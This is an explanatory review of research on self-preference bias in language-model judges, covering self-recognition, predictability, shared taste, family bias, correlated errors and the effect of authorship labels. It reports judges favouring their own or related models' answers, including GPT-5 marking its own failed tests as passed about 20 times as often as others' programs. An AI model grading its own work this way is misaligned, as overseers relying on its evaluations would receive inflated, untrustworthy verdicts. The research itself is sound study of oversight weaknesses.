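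Panickssery and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning did not introduce a hidden factor of its own. The length row suggests a different reading. After learning to pick the longer summary, GPT-3.5 picked its own CNN/DailyMail summary only 17% of the time when asked which it wrote, and 19% when asked which it preferred. Probably its own summaries were usually shorter, and it kept picking the longer one whatever the question. If so, training on one question changed the answers to the others because the prompts are so alike. The models trained on recognition could have carried their answers over in the same way, in which case the straight line is weak evidence about why an untrained model prefers its own text.

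Panickssery and colleagues discuss cues such as length. They argue that if a model recognises its own text by its wordiness, training on wordiness should raise both its self-recognition and self-preference scores, and that this would not count against their claim. That seems right, but it doesn't address answers that carry over from one prompt to another.

The causation could also run the other way, if a model's own text is better and the model identifies it by its quality. Panickssery and colleagues tested one version of this, that fine-tuning had improved the models' writing. They had the judges compare summaries from the fine-tuned and original models, excluding runs that had damaged the model so badly that some summaries contained only the characters "1" and "2". The average preference for the new summaries was 0.46, slightly below the 0.5 that would mean no preference, so better writing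 does not explain the rise in self-preference. The test does not rule out that a model asked "which did you write?" simply picks the summary it rates higher.

In a last experiment, the researchers labelled each summary with its source, either correctly or with the labels swapped. GPT-4's preference for its own XSUM summaries was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped ones, so it favoured the rival's summary when that summary carried GPT-4's name. On CNN/DailyMail, swapping the labels lowered GPT-4's score only from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2's scores did not change on either dataset. Stating who wrote a summary can therefore sometimes change a verdict. But the prompt supplied the authorship, so the result can't show that a judge infers it from unlabelled text.

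Panickssery and colleagues call their results initial evidence. They write that confirming the causal hypothesis would take tools for tracing a model's internal workings that did not yet exist, and that they had not controlled for the true quality of the summaries. When Roytburg and colleagues re-ran the experiment with controls for quality, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 no longer favoured their own summaries. Panickssery and colleagues found that models better at recognising their own text show more self-preference, but this does not establish that a judge prefers a particular summary because it recognised it. To test this, they suggested rewording text so that the judge no longer recognises it, which other researchers later did.

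### Do models recognise their own text at all?

Several studies since have found little or no self-recognition. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) adapted the security questions that banks use to check a customer's identity. They asked ten models to write questions whose answers would help them tell their own responses from another model's. One question asked for an invented entity with three unique attributes, which has no correct answer and so should reveal a model's habits. All ten models then answered the questions without knowing their purpose. The researchers removed answers that named a model or a company, then showed each model a question with two, three or five answers and asked which one was its own.

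A few models passed 90% on particular questions, often because of easily spotted habits. Llama 3 70B tends to open with a compliment or excitement, and Claude 3 Opus often begins by saying that as an AI system it can't help. Overall, though, the models picked the stronger model's answer, whether or not it was their own. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. The pattern was much the same when Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they preferred instead of which they had written.

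Davidson and colleagues conjecture that preference training explains apparent self-recognition, a possibility the summary study left open. Developers train assistants towards responses that people rate highly, so a model may come to treat any very good response as something it would write. A strong model would then appear to recognise itself because its answers are usually the best in the set. Some evidence doesn't fit this account. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B picked their own answers 62% and 67% of the time even when the answers had no telltale opening or refusal, although both are also among the stronger models in the group.

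*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. In one task, a model saw a single text and said whether it had written it. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, below the 90% a model would get by always saying no, since it wrote only a tenth of the texts. In the other task, the model chose the author from a list of all ten. Accuracy was between 10% and 11%, about the same as guessing.

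On the long texts, 97.7% of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, though those families had written only 40% of the texts. Some models' written reasoning often linked good writing with these families. In one case, GPT-5 attributed a text to Claude because it contained a "not merely X but Y" construction. The text was by Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model in the study.

Bai and colleagues conclude that recognition is probably not the main cause of self-preference, since a model can't favour a text for being its own if it can't identify the author. They suspect that stylistic patterns familiar from training are responsible. But a model might respond differently to its own text and still fail both of their tests, which require more than recognition. To choose the right name from a list, a model has to know what it is called, and GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as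 a fake name. The yes-or-no task also depends on how willing a model is to claim authorship. In one case, GPT-5 wrote that claiming a text without certainty was not a good idea.

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code to explain why the studies disagree. Models recognized their own text better when they saw two texts rather than one, and when the text appeared as material from the user rather than as their own earlier turns. Recognition also varied a good deal with the type of task. A study of paired summaries and a study of single essays can therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be correct.

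St. Amand and colleagues also confirmed the pattern that Davidson and colleagues had found. They measured each model's strength by its rating on Arena, a public leaderboard based on human votes. Models recognised their own text almost perfectly against much weaker rivals, but did worse than chance against stronger ones. When the models compared two texts, their recognition scores accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in their preference scores, depending on the task. But the difference in strength explained only about a quarter to a third of the variation in recognition. The researchers also estimated how often each model would recognise its own text against a rival of equal strength. When both texts came from the user, the estimate was above 50% for 21 of 23 model set-ups, and clearly above it for 17.

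Some current models seem to have a modest ability to recognise their own text, beyond picking the better one. But the estimate comes from a fitted line, and when the researchers kept only pairs of nearly equal strength, they had too little data to settle the question. They also did not control for length or correctness.

### What recognition looks like inside a model

*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) investigates how a small open model might recognize its own text. (This is Nina Panickssery; Arjun Panickssery led the summary study.) At first, Llama 3 8B was very good at telling its text from that of humans and other models, but it was relying partly on length, since its texts were often longer. After the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, the model could still distinguish its own writing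 from human writing, but it mostly lost the ability to distinguish it from other models' writing.

Ackerman and Panickssery compared the chat version of the model with the base version, which had not had the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Shown one text at a time, the chat model separated its own writing from human writing with 57% to 66% accuracy on three of four collections. The base model stayed at about 50% on all four. They infer that the chat model learned what its own output looks like during this training. They also considered a rival explanation based on perplexity, in which a judge simply favours text it finds predictable. The model's own text was usually much more predictable to it than human text, but its answers about authorship barely correlated with predictability.

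Next they looked at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They took cases where the model had correctly identified its own text or a human's, and calculated the difference between the average activations for the two. This difference is a vector, a direction in the space of activations. When they added the vector while the model was answering, the model claimed to have written whatever text it saw. When they subtracted it, the model denied writing anything. When they removed this direction from the activations altogether, the model claimed authorship in under 30% of cases instead of about half. Adding the vector only while the model was reading a text was enough to change which of two texts it picked as its own.

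This is good evidence that the model's claims of authorship depend on an internal representation. It is less clear that the representation stands for "text by this particular model". The texts that activated it most strongly were cheerful and conversational, and those at the opposite end were unpleasant or highly technical. The representation may instead track the chat-assistant style that many models share. That would explain why Llama 3 could tell its writing from a person's but usually not from another assistant's. Most studies of self-preference compare one model's output with another's, where such a signal would help little.

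Larger models may have a more specific signal. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured models' entropy, or uncertainty about each next token, as they read text from various sources. Each of five chat models had lower entropy on its own text than on any other model's. The difference was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew steadily with size up to about 70 billion. Unearned self-preference also seemed to grow with size in the Qwen series, so the two may be linked. But a judge may have a signal and not use it, as the perplexity result for Llama 3 illustrates.

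*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether models can detect their own internal states. In its experiments, models distinguished intended outputs from unintended ones by checking the text against their earlier activations, and the paper suggests that self-recognition might work the same way. A judge in a separate call has no activations from writing the text, so this mechanism probably matters only when the model writes and judges in one conversation.

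### Training a model to claim another model's text

St. Amand and colleagues also ran a stronger version of the fine-tuning experiment. They trained three open models to recognise their own text, then used them as judges on AlpacaEval, where each judge ranked all the models' answers to 805 instructions, including its own. After training on pairs of texts from the user, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average than before, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower after most forms of training.

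Training a model to recognise its own text may only make it more sensitive to style in general. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-OSS 20B to identify Qwen's text as its own. As a judge, it then ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. Qwen, trained to identify the text of the larger GPT-OSS 120B as its own, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher. In both cases, the preference shifted toward the text the model had learned to identify as its own, which a general sensitivity to style would not predict.

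This is the best experimental support for the causal claim so far, because the judge favoured text that it had not written. The ranking task was also less like the training task than in the summary study, so it is harder to attribute the result to a habit of giving the same answer. That explanation still can't be ruled out, since the effect was largest for the kind of training closest to the judging task, and weaker and less consistent for the others. Training may have taught the models to pick out text with certain features, whether or not they treated that text as their own. All of these results come from models deliberately trained to claim authorship, so they show what recognition can do to a judge's verdicts, but not how much it affects the verdicts of ordinary judges.

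### Rewording answers to hide the author

The direct test on ordinary judges is to change the text. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, used multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Each model gave its choice and a short reason, and the judges then compared pairs of answers in which exactly one choice was correct. Before changing any text, Mahbub and Feng found a correlation of 0.63 between a judge's preference for its own answer and its claim to have written it, in cases where that answer was wrong.

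The researchers then had a separate model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges became less likely to identify the answer as their own, and also less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. Thirty annotators compared 500 answers before and after the edit, with five votes on each, and found no difference in quality. Judges with no answer of their own in the pair also reacted much less to the same edits, which is hard to explain by a change in quality.

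Recognition may not have caused the change in verdicts. The paper's appendix gives figures for four more judges, whose recognition changed only slightly.

| Judge | Picks the correct rival answer: original | Picks the correct rival answer: after synonyms | Recognises own answer: original | Recognises own answer: after synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
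| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Mistral-Small picked its own wrong answer 73% of the time but correctly identified which answer it had written only 8% of the time. Even if some of those failures were answers that changed with the order of the texts, it was hardly preferring what it took to be its own work. It also improved the most after the synonym edit, although it had rarely recognised its own answers before the edit. GPT-OSS 20B and Kimi K2 fit better with the idea that self-recognition causes self-preference, since they recognised their answers fairly often and strongly favoured them.

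Mahbub and Feng found something similar when they had a third model restyle code without changing what it did. Llama 3.3 70B, judging its own faulty programs against correct ones by GPT-3.5, chose the correct program 23% of the time before the restyling and 55% after it. Its recognition of its own programs stayed at about 14%. The percentages imply only about 22 cases, so this comparison is weak evidence, but across the table, larger losses in recognition don't consistently come with larger gains in accuracy.

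The synonym edit can also lower a judge's accuracy. If it weakens a judge's preference for its own answer, it should do so whether that answer is right or wrong. Across both cases, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, by as much as 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest judges in the study.

Since small edits had reduced self-preference, Mahbub and Feng tried a larger one. They had the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's own style. Recognition and unearned self-preference both went up, though both should have fallen if the judge recognized its answers by style. The researchers' explanation is that once the styles matched, the judge relied on content and picked the answer it agreed with, which they call "shared belief". A judge asked which answer it wrote can do well by choosing the one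 that gives the option it would choose itself.

To compare the two influences, they swapped the reasons, so that the judge saw the correct option with a reason it had generated itself, and its own wrong option with a reason from the competitor. The three larger judges moved towards the correct option, so the wording of the reason could outweigh their earlier choice. The two smaller judges did worse than before. However, a larger model may write more persuasive reasons, and Mahbub and Feng acknowledge that they did not control for this.

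The paraphrasing result limits how much rewording can reduce self-preference. Mahbub and Feng point out that to remove it completely, a judge would have to set aside its own view of what is correct, and then it could hardly judge at all. The result also makes "recognition" harder to define. If a judge labels an answer as its own because it agrees with the answer, and prefers the answer for the same reason, recognition and preference will be correlated although neither causes the other.

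### Changing the judge instead of the text

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) altered the judge's activations and left the text unchanged. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared its own summaries of XSUM articles with GPT-3.5's, and a panel of three other models supplied the gold labels. The researchers used steering vectors, which are fixed sets of numbers added to the activations, similar to the one Ackerman and Panickssery used for authorship. But Barzdukas and colleagues built theirs from biased and unbiased verdicts, and never asked the judge which summary it had written.

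Three of their four vectors reversed 97% of the verdicts in which the judge had wrongly picked its own summary. A warning about self-preference in the prompt reversed none. But the vectors also reversed verdicts that had been right. With authorship hidden, one of them flipped 87% of the cases in which the judge had rightly chosen its own summary, and only 23% of those in which it had rightly chosen GPT-3.5's. This looks like a push away from the judge's own text regardless of merit. Another vector flipped about half of the correct verdicts of both kinds. Extra training on corrected verdicts reversed only 49% of the biased ones but disturbed about a tenth of the correct ones, which makes it the more selective method. (Mahbub and Feng describe the steering result as a change from 0.47 to 0.93 in legitimate self-preference. Those two numbers are flip rates for different vectors.)

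So a direction in the activations can control whether this judge favours its own summaries, but the experiment doesn't show that the direction has anything to do with recognition. An informative test would be to apply the authorship vector from Ackerman and Panickssery to a judge that is comparing answers for quality, leaving the answers unchanged. If the judge's preference followed the vector, that would be direct evidence that self-recognition causes self-preference. Neither study ran this test.

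### How well the causal claim holds up

Some recent results on stronger judges fit the idea that recognition matters. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found that the bias was related to a judge's ability to identify its own outputs. The bias was also much worse when judges compared two answers than when they checked one at a time, and recognition is also easier with two texts. In a study by Chae and colleagues, judges scored selections of story elements, so there was no prose style to recognise. This may be why the controls removed the overall self-preference, which Chae and colleagues take as broadly consistent with the recognition account.

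Other results fit poorly with the idea that self-recognition causes self-preference. Ansari and colleagues told their eight medical judges which model had written each answer, and this reduced the bias by about 8%. It should have increased the bias if judges favour answers they know to be their own and don't always recognise them unaided. The judges also favoured answers from another model in their own family about as much as they favoured their own, so the bias does not depend on a judge identifying the exact model. In the rubric study, GPT-5 wrongly marked failed tests as passed about 20 times as often for its own programs as for programs by unrelated models. Recognition might explain this, but a simpler possible cause is that a model tends to miss the same mistakes when it checks a program as when it writes one.

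It seems fairly well established that training a judge to claim certain texts as its own can make it prefer them, and that small features of a judge's own wording can affect its verdicts. The evidence that untrained judges favour their text because they recognise it is much weaker. Most of it is correlational, and the same correlation would appear if a judge picked the text it finds better, or agrees with, both when asked which text it wrote and when asked which is better. The synonym experiment comes closest to testing the causal claim, but swapping words changes how predictable a text is to the judge as well as how recognisable it is, and some judges became fairer with almost no change in recognition. I expect that recognition contributes to the bias for some strong models in pairwise comparisons, but that it is a poor general explanation.

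## Familiarity and shared taste: favouring one's own work without knowing it

A language model can favour its own work without recognising it. A model mostly writes tokens to which it assigns high probability, so it also tends to assign high probability to its own text when judging it. If judges give higher marks to text they find probable, a model's own answers will win more often than they should. Other writers' answers that the model finds equally probable would get the same advantage, because on this account authorship has no effect of its own.

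Some evaluators from 2023 scored summaries by their probability. Judges that write out a verdict don't calculate it this way, so researchers have had to test whether they still favour probable text.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a particular model. The researcher records the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next. Suppose these are 0.625, 0.5 and 0.4 for a three-token phrase. Their product is 0.125, and its cube root is 0.5, so the model gave a typical token a probability of one half. Perplexity is one divided by that figure, here 2. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the typical probability would be 0.25 and the perplexity 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

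perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

The same text has a different perplexity for each model. Low perplexity doesn't imply quality, since clichés and repeated sentences are easy to predict.

### Do judges favour predictable text?

*Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reported that LLM judges overrated probable texts and underrated improbable ones on two tasks, including grammar correction, and suggested that this might explain self-preference. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that GPT-4 favoured low-perplexity summaries more than human experts did, although other systems had written them. GPT-4's ratings also fell as the perplexity of the source article rose, while the experts' ratings showed no such relationship. Because GPT-4 was grading the summaries and not the articles, this looks like a response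 to familiarity rather than to the quality of the summary.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, made the fullest case that perplexity explains self-preference. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Eight of the models that wrote those answers judged the pairs in both orders, using the MT-Bench prompt. The bias score measures how much more often a judge agreed with the voters when they preferred its own answer than when they preferred the rival's.

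GPT-4 had the highest score. It agreed with the voters on 94.5% of the pairs in which they chose GPT-4's answer and 42.5% of those in which they chose the rival's, a difference of 0.520. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, two open models, came next. Three other open models scored below zero, meaning they underrated their own answers.

GPT-4's score probably overstates its bias, because people sometimes vote for the worse answer. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 90% of pairs, and voters identify the better answer 90% of the time. They will then choose the rival's answer in 18% of pairs, and half of those choices will be wrong. A judge that never made a mistake would agree with the voters on 99% of the pairs they gave to GPT-4 and on 50% of the pairs they gave to the rival, so its bias score would be 0.49. In the pairs used to calculate GPT-4's actual score, voters chose its answer 88% of the time,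 close to the 82% in this example. The same arithmetic gives a negative score to a fair judge whose own answers are usually worse, which may explain why some weak models scored below zero.

The perplexity analysis doesn't depend on that score. Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared how often the judge and the human voters chose each answer. They could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which left six judges. Four of them (the two Vicuna models, Koala and OpenAssistant's Pythia model) favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models showed the same tendency, though none of the pairs contained their own answers.

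Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs with the judge's own answer from those without it. For the same four judges, an answer with a given perplexity advantage won about as often in both groups. On average, each judge's own answers were more predictable to it than other models' answers. They conclude that self-preference exists because models prefer familiar text, whoever wrote it. This is reasonable evidence for small open models from 2023, but it leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the largest apparent bias.

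As a remedy, they propose combining several judges and giving less weight to a judge's vote on text that has low perplexity for that judge, but they did not test this. They also note that high-perplexity text often concerns subjects a model rarely met in training and understands poorly, so the rule could give the most weight to the judges that know least about the subject.

### Predictability or a single standard of good writing

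Familiarity could affect a verdict in two ways. A judge might give text higher marks because the text is predictable to it. Or the model might have a single standard of good writing, which shapes both the text it produces and the marks it gives. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, compare this second possibility to a person who imitates an admired author. Such a person would rate both their own writing and the admired author's highly because they like the style.

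One of Wataoka and colleagues' examples of GPT-4's bias fits the idea of a single standard. A user typed "Please list the blue items". GPT-4 wrote that it couldn't see the user's surroundings and then listed some common blue things, while GPT-3.5 only gave a list. Both answers were reasonable, but the human voter preferred GPT-3.5's and GPT-4 preferred its own. GPT-4 seems to follow a policy of stating its limits first, and it would presumably reward another model for doing the same.

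The two explanations predict different results for an answer that is predictable but poor, such as a vague one full of stock phrases. It should do well against a sharper, less expected answer if predictability itself raises the score, but lose if the judge applies a standard. Wataoka and colleagues did not test this. The explanations are hard to separate for a trained assistant, because training raises the probability of answers that people approved of. An answer that meets the model's standard will therefore usually also have low perplexity.

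Some evidence suggests that models share a standard. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that the style of the answers and the data used in a judge's later training can both affect its self-preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined data on which texts models choose and which model wrote each one, and found no detectable extra preference for the chooser's own model. If models generally favour model-written text, most of a judge's preference for its own work would extend to its competitors' work. St. Amand and colleagues found that models often claim the better of two texts as their own. A shared standard could also explain this, since a model would naturally attribute to itself the text that best fits its standard.

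Chae and colleagues argue that their results count against the perplexity account. Each of their judges selected story elements in a distinct pattern, so its own selections should have been the most familiar to it, yet the overall self-preference disappeared under their controls. But perplexity depends largely on wording, and these judges were scoring selections, not prose they had written. The result may be a bigger problem for the idea that a model selects and judges by a single standard, because a model that selects what it considers best should also rate that selection highest.

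Some judges mark down their own work, which is hard to explain if familiarity always helps. According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Yang and colleagues tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, and eight favoured their own answers while nine disfavoured them. A model's own text is normally the most predictable to it, so predictability should have pushed all 20 towards their own answers. But Yang and colleagues subtract a baseline meant to remove each judge's general stylistic preferences, and this may also remove part of the effect of familiarity.

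### Models from the same family

Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so familiarity and shared taste should both extend to them. Spiliopoulou and colleagues included this possibility in the regression they used to estimate self-preference. Leaving aside constants for each judge's severity and for the quality being rated, such as completeness or faithfulness, it has this form:

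judge's score = β × human score + γ × (own answer) + λ × (relative's answer) + error

Here γ is the bonus for a judge's own answers, as before. The new term, λ, is a bonus that applies only when another model in the judge's family wrote the answer.

The estimate of λ was positive for the GPT and Claude families. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, gave extra credit to both Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Llama and Mistral judges gave no bonus to other models in their families. The bonuses for a judge's own answers were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, but the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about the same amount. The family bonuses remained substantial when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with the average scores of LLM judges from other families.

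Imprecise human scores could inflate the family bonus as well as γ. *Who Judges Matters* avoids this by keeping the candidate fixed and changing the judge. Judges from four open model families compared answers to 194 prompts in both orders, and no judge saw its own text. The table shows how often each family's answers won, counting a verdict that changed with the order as half a win.

| Family that wrote the answer | Wins with a judge from the same family | Average wins with the other three judges |
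|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every family did better with its own judge than with the others, by between 3 and 8 percentage points. Qwen and Yi had the same bias by this measure. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families would have made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

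The study also measured how predictable the first 400 characters of each answer were to the judge. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families. These correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4, the values in the numerical example above.

With controls for quality and length, an answer's odds of winning were about 35% higher when the judge and candidate came from the same model family. Adding predictability to the regression reduced this to about 12%. The paper reports this as a 61% reduction on the log-odds scale but cautions against reading it as a causal share, because answers from the same family might be both more predictable and closer to what the judge considers good. A separate measure of similarity between the judge's and candidate's styles did not predict the verdicts, but it captured only broad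 similarity, not details such as lists and hedging.

Ansari and colleagues' medical judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places closer to the top than judges from other families did. That average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, which it placed 1.22 places higher than the seven other judges did. Together, these figures imply that a judge ranked its relative's answer roughly 1.2 places higher, and its own roughly 1.4 places higher, than judges from other families did. Self-preference was much the same, at 1.26 places, when the judges received no marking criteria, so it wasn't simply a result of criteria that favoured each judge's style.

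Family preference does not appear in every study. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 graded their own and each other's answers against a fixed marking scheme. Luna gave its own answers an average of 0.874 and Sonnet's 0.886, while Sonnet gave Luna's 0.861 and its own 0.864. Both rated Sonnet's answers slightly higher, and Luna did so by a larger margin, whereas family preference would make Sonnet's margin larger. With only one model from each family, this is weak evidence about families in general. It suggests that a detailed marking scheme can leave little room for taste in some tasks, although *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found that judges still favoured models from their own family when using objective checklists.

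### Judges that share a candidate's mistakes

On a question with a right answer, a judge may favour another model because they believe the same wrong thing. To study this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, needed a measure of similarity that did not simply reward two models for both being accurate. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

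CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 60% of a set of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would both be right on 36% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on about 5%, so they would agree on about 41% by chance. If they actually agree on 70%, CAPA is (0.70 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.49. Independent models would score 0, and models that always agreed would score 1. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, so two models that narrowly choose different options still count as similar.

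Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions, once as multiple choice and once as free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar the models were, and had nine judges mark the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Similar models also tend to be accurate, and after the researchers allowed for accuracy the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, though it remained significant for every judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked the small Qwen2.5-7B correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67%, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

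Accuracy on multiple-choice questions only roughly measures the quality of free-text answers, so some of the remaining correlation may reflect real differences in quality. Goel and colleagues also note that they have not shown causation. Showing it would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and no one yet has a good method for this.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a simple mechanism that could produce such a correlation. The study used a judge's own answers as the answer key, so a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Judges then overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because the key marked those models wrong whenever they were right and the judge was not. A real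 judge doesn't necessarily compare each answer with its own, but without an answer key it has to rely on what it has learned.

Both teams found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and the trend was clearer among models trained to follow instructions. Kim and colleagues examined 71 models on one public leaderboard and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate pairs agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers.

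Part of this trend may come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer will count as sharing a mistake, and such questions make up a larger part of a strong model's apparent errors. But judges from different developers clearly have a lot in common.

More recent studies also find a large overlap in models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. However, the human figures come from other research, and any unexpected event will make most forecasters wrong in the same direction.

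### Telling familiarity from recognition

If familiarity causes the bias, a judge should favour another model's text that it finds highly predictable about as much as its own. If recognition causes the bias, the judge should favour that text only when it mistakes it for its own. The comparisons in Wataoka and colleagues and *Who Judges Matters* come close to testing this, and both fit the familiarity explanation better. But neither study controlled how predictable the answers were, so the more predictable answers may also have had other qualities that the judges rewarded.

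The reverse test would make the judge's own text improbable while keeping it recognisable and equally good. The bias should shrink if it comes from familiarity and persist if it comes from recognition. The synonym edits that Mahbub and Feng tested can't separate these explanations, since they probably changed both the text's probability and its recognisability.

The excess self-preference that Roytburg and colleagues found after their controls could also come from either cause. The control was another model's wrong answer, which would normally be less predictable to the judge than its own.

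An experiment could separate the effects of predictability and recognition. The judge would write many answers to each question, and researchers would keep some to which it assigns high probability and some to which it assigns low probability. They would select a rival model's answers in the same way, based on the judge's probabilities, and use human ratings to match all four groups for quality. If only predictability mattered, the judge would favour the probable answers from both models equally. If only recognition mattered, it would favour its own answers, whether probable or improbable, provided it could still identify the improbable ones. *Who Judges Matters* calls for a test that varies predictability while holding quality fixed, but none of the studies described here has run one.

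## Labels and assigned names: the score follows what the judge is told

A judge can recognise its own work, or find it familiar, only from the work itself. Researchers can test for a separate influence by keeping the work the same and changing what the prompt tells the judge. They can label the work with a true or false author, or give the judge a different name. Both changes affect scores, and judges often favour work they did not produce if the prompt attributes it to them.

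### Story elements instead of prose

Most tests of labels have used model-written text, where a judge might also respond to its own style. Chae and colleagues avoided this by having their ten models select text instead of writing it. Each model received the same 200 one-sentence story elements, describing events, characters, settings and styles, and picked the 20 it judged most useful for a single story. Each model did this 30 times, which gave 300 selections containing none of the models' own wording.

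The selections still differed from model to model. Two selections by GPT-5.5 shared about 12 of their 20 elements on average, while two random selections would share about 2. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the five most similar ones identified the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

All ten models then scored all 300 selections without labels. The four criteria were originality, coherence, "tellability" (whether the story has a point worth telling) and "dimensionality" (how far the elements depend on one another). Chae and colleagues estimated self-preference with a regression of this form:

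score = constant + β × (own selection) + judge effect + selector effect + selection effect + error

As in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' regression, the judge effect absorbs severity. The other two effects absorb quality, which leaves β as the extra credit judges give their own selections.

With all ten judges, β was +0.181 on the 7-point scale. Two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, barely varied their marks, putting at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores for every criterion. Such a judge will appear to favour itself whenever the other judges mark its selections down. Without these two, β was +0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to +0.06). On originality alone, the remaining judges scored their own selections slightly lower than other models'.

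The average effect can be zero even if some judges favor their own selections and others penalize theirs. Before any controls, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower and the smaller Qwen model 0.90 lower. When Chae and colleagues let β vary by judge, they found no significant average effect, but the judges' individual effects had a standard deviation of 0.41 points. The blind experiment is therefore good evidence against a tendency common to all these models, but weaker evidence about any one of them.

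### "Your own selection" and "another language model"

For the second experiment, Chae and colleagues made 40 pairs of selections for each judge, each pairing one of the judge's own selections with one by another model. The judge had already scored both blind, and the scores differed by at most 0.25 overall and one point on any criterion. The judge then scored every selection, one at a time, once with a label calling it "your own selection" and once with a label attributing it to "another language model", so each label was true half the time. The table gives the average scores.

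| Who actually made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The self-label raised scores by a little over 0.4 points whoever had made the selection, about 7% of the distance between the lowest and highest marks. The true author changed scores by at most 0.02 points. All ten judges gave higher scores under the self-label. The effect was larger for dimensionality (0.57) and originality (0.53) than for tellability (0.32) and coherence (0.29). A judge can check coherence by looking for contradictions between the elements, so a label may influence that mark less.

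Eight judges scored selections significantly higher under the self-label than with no label, and eight scored them significantly lower under the other-label than with no label. Six judges did both. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised their scores under the self-label but did not lower them under the other-label. GPT-5.5 lowered its scores by 0.34 points under the other-label but did not raise them under the self-label.

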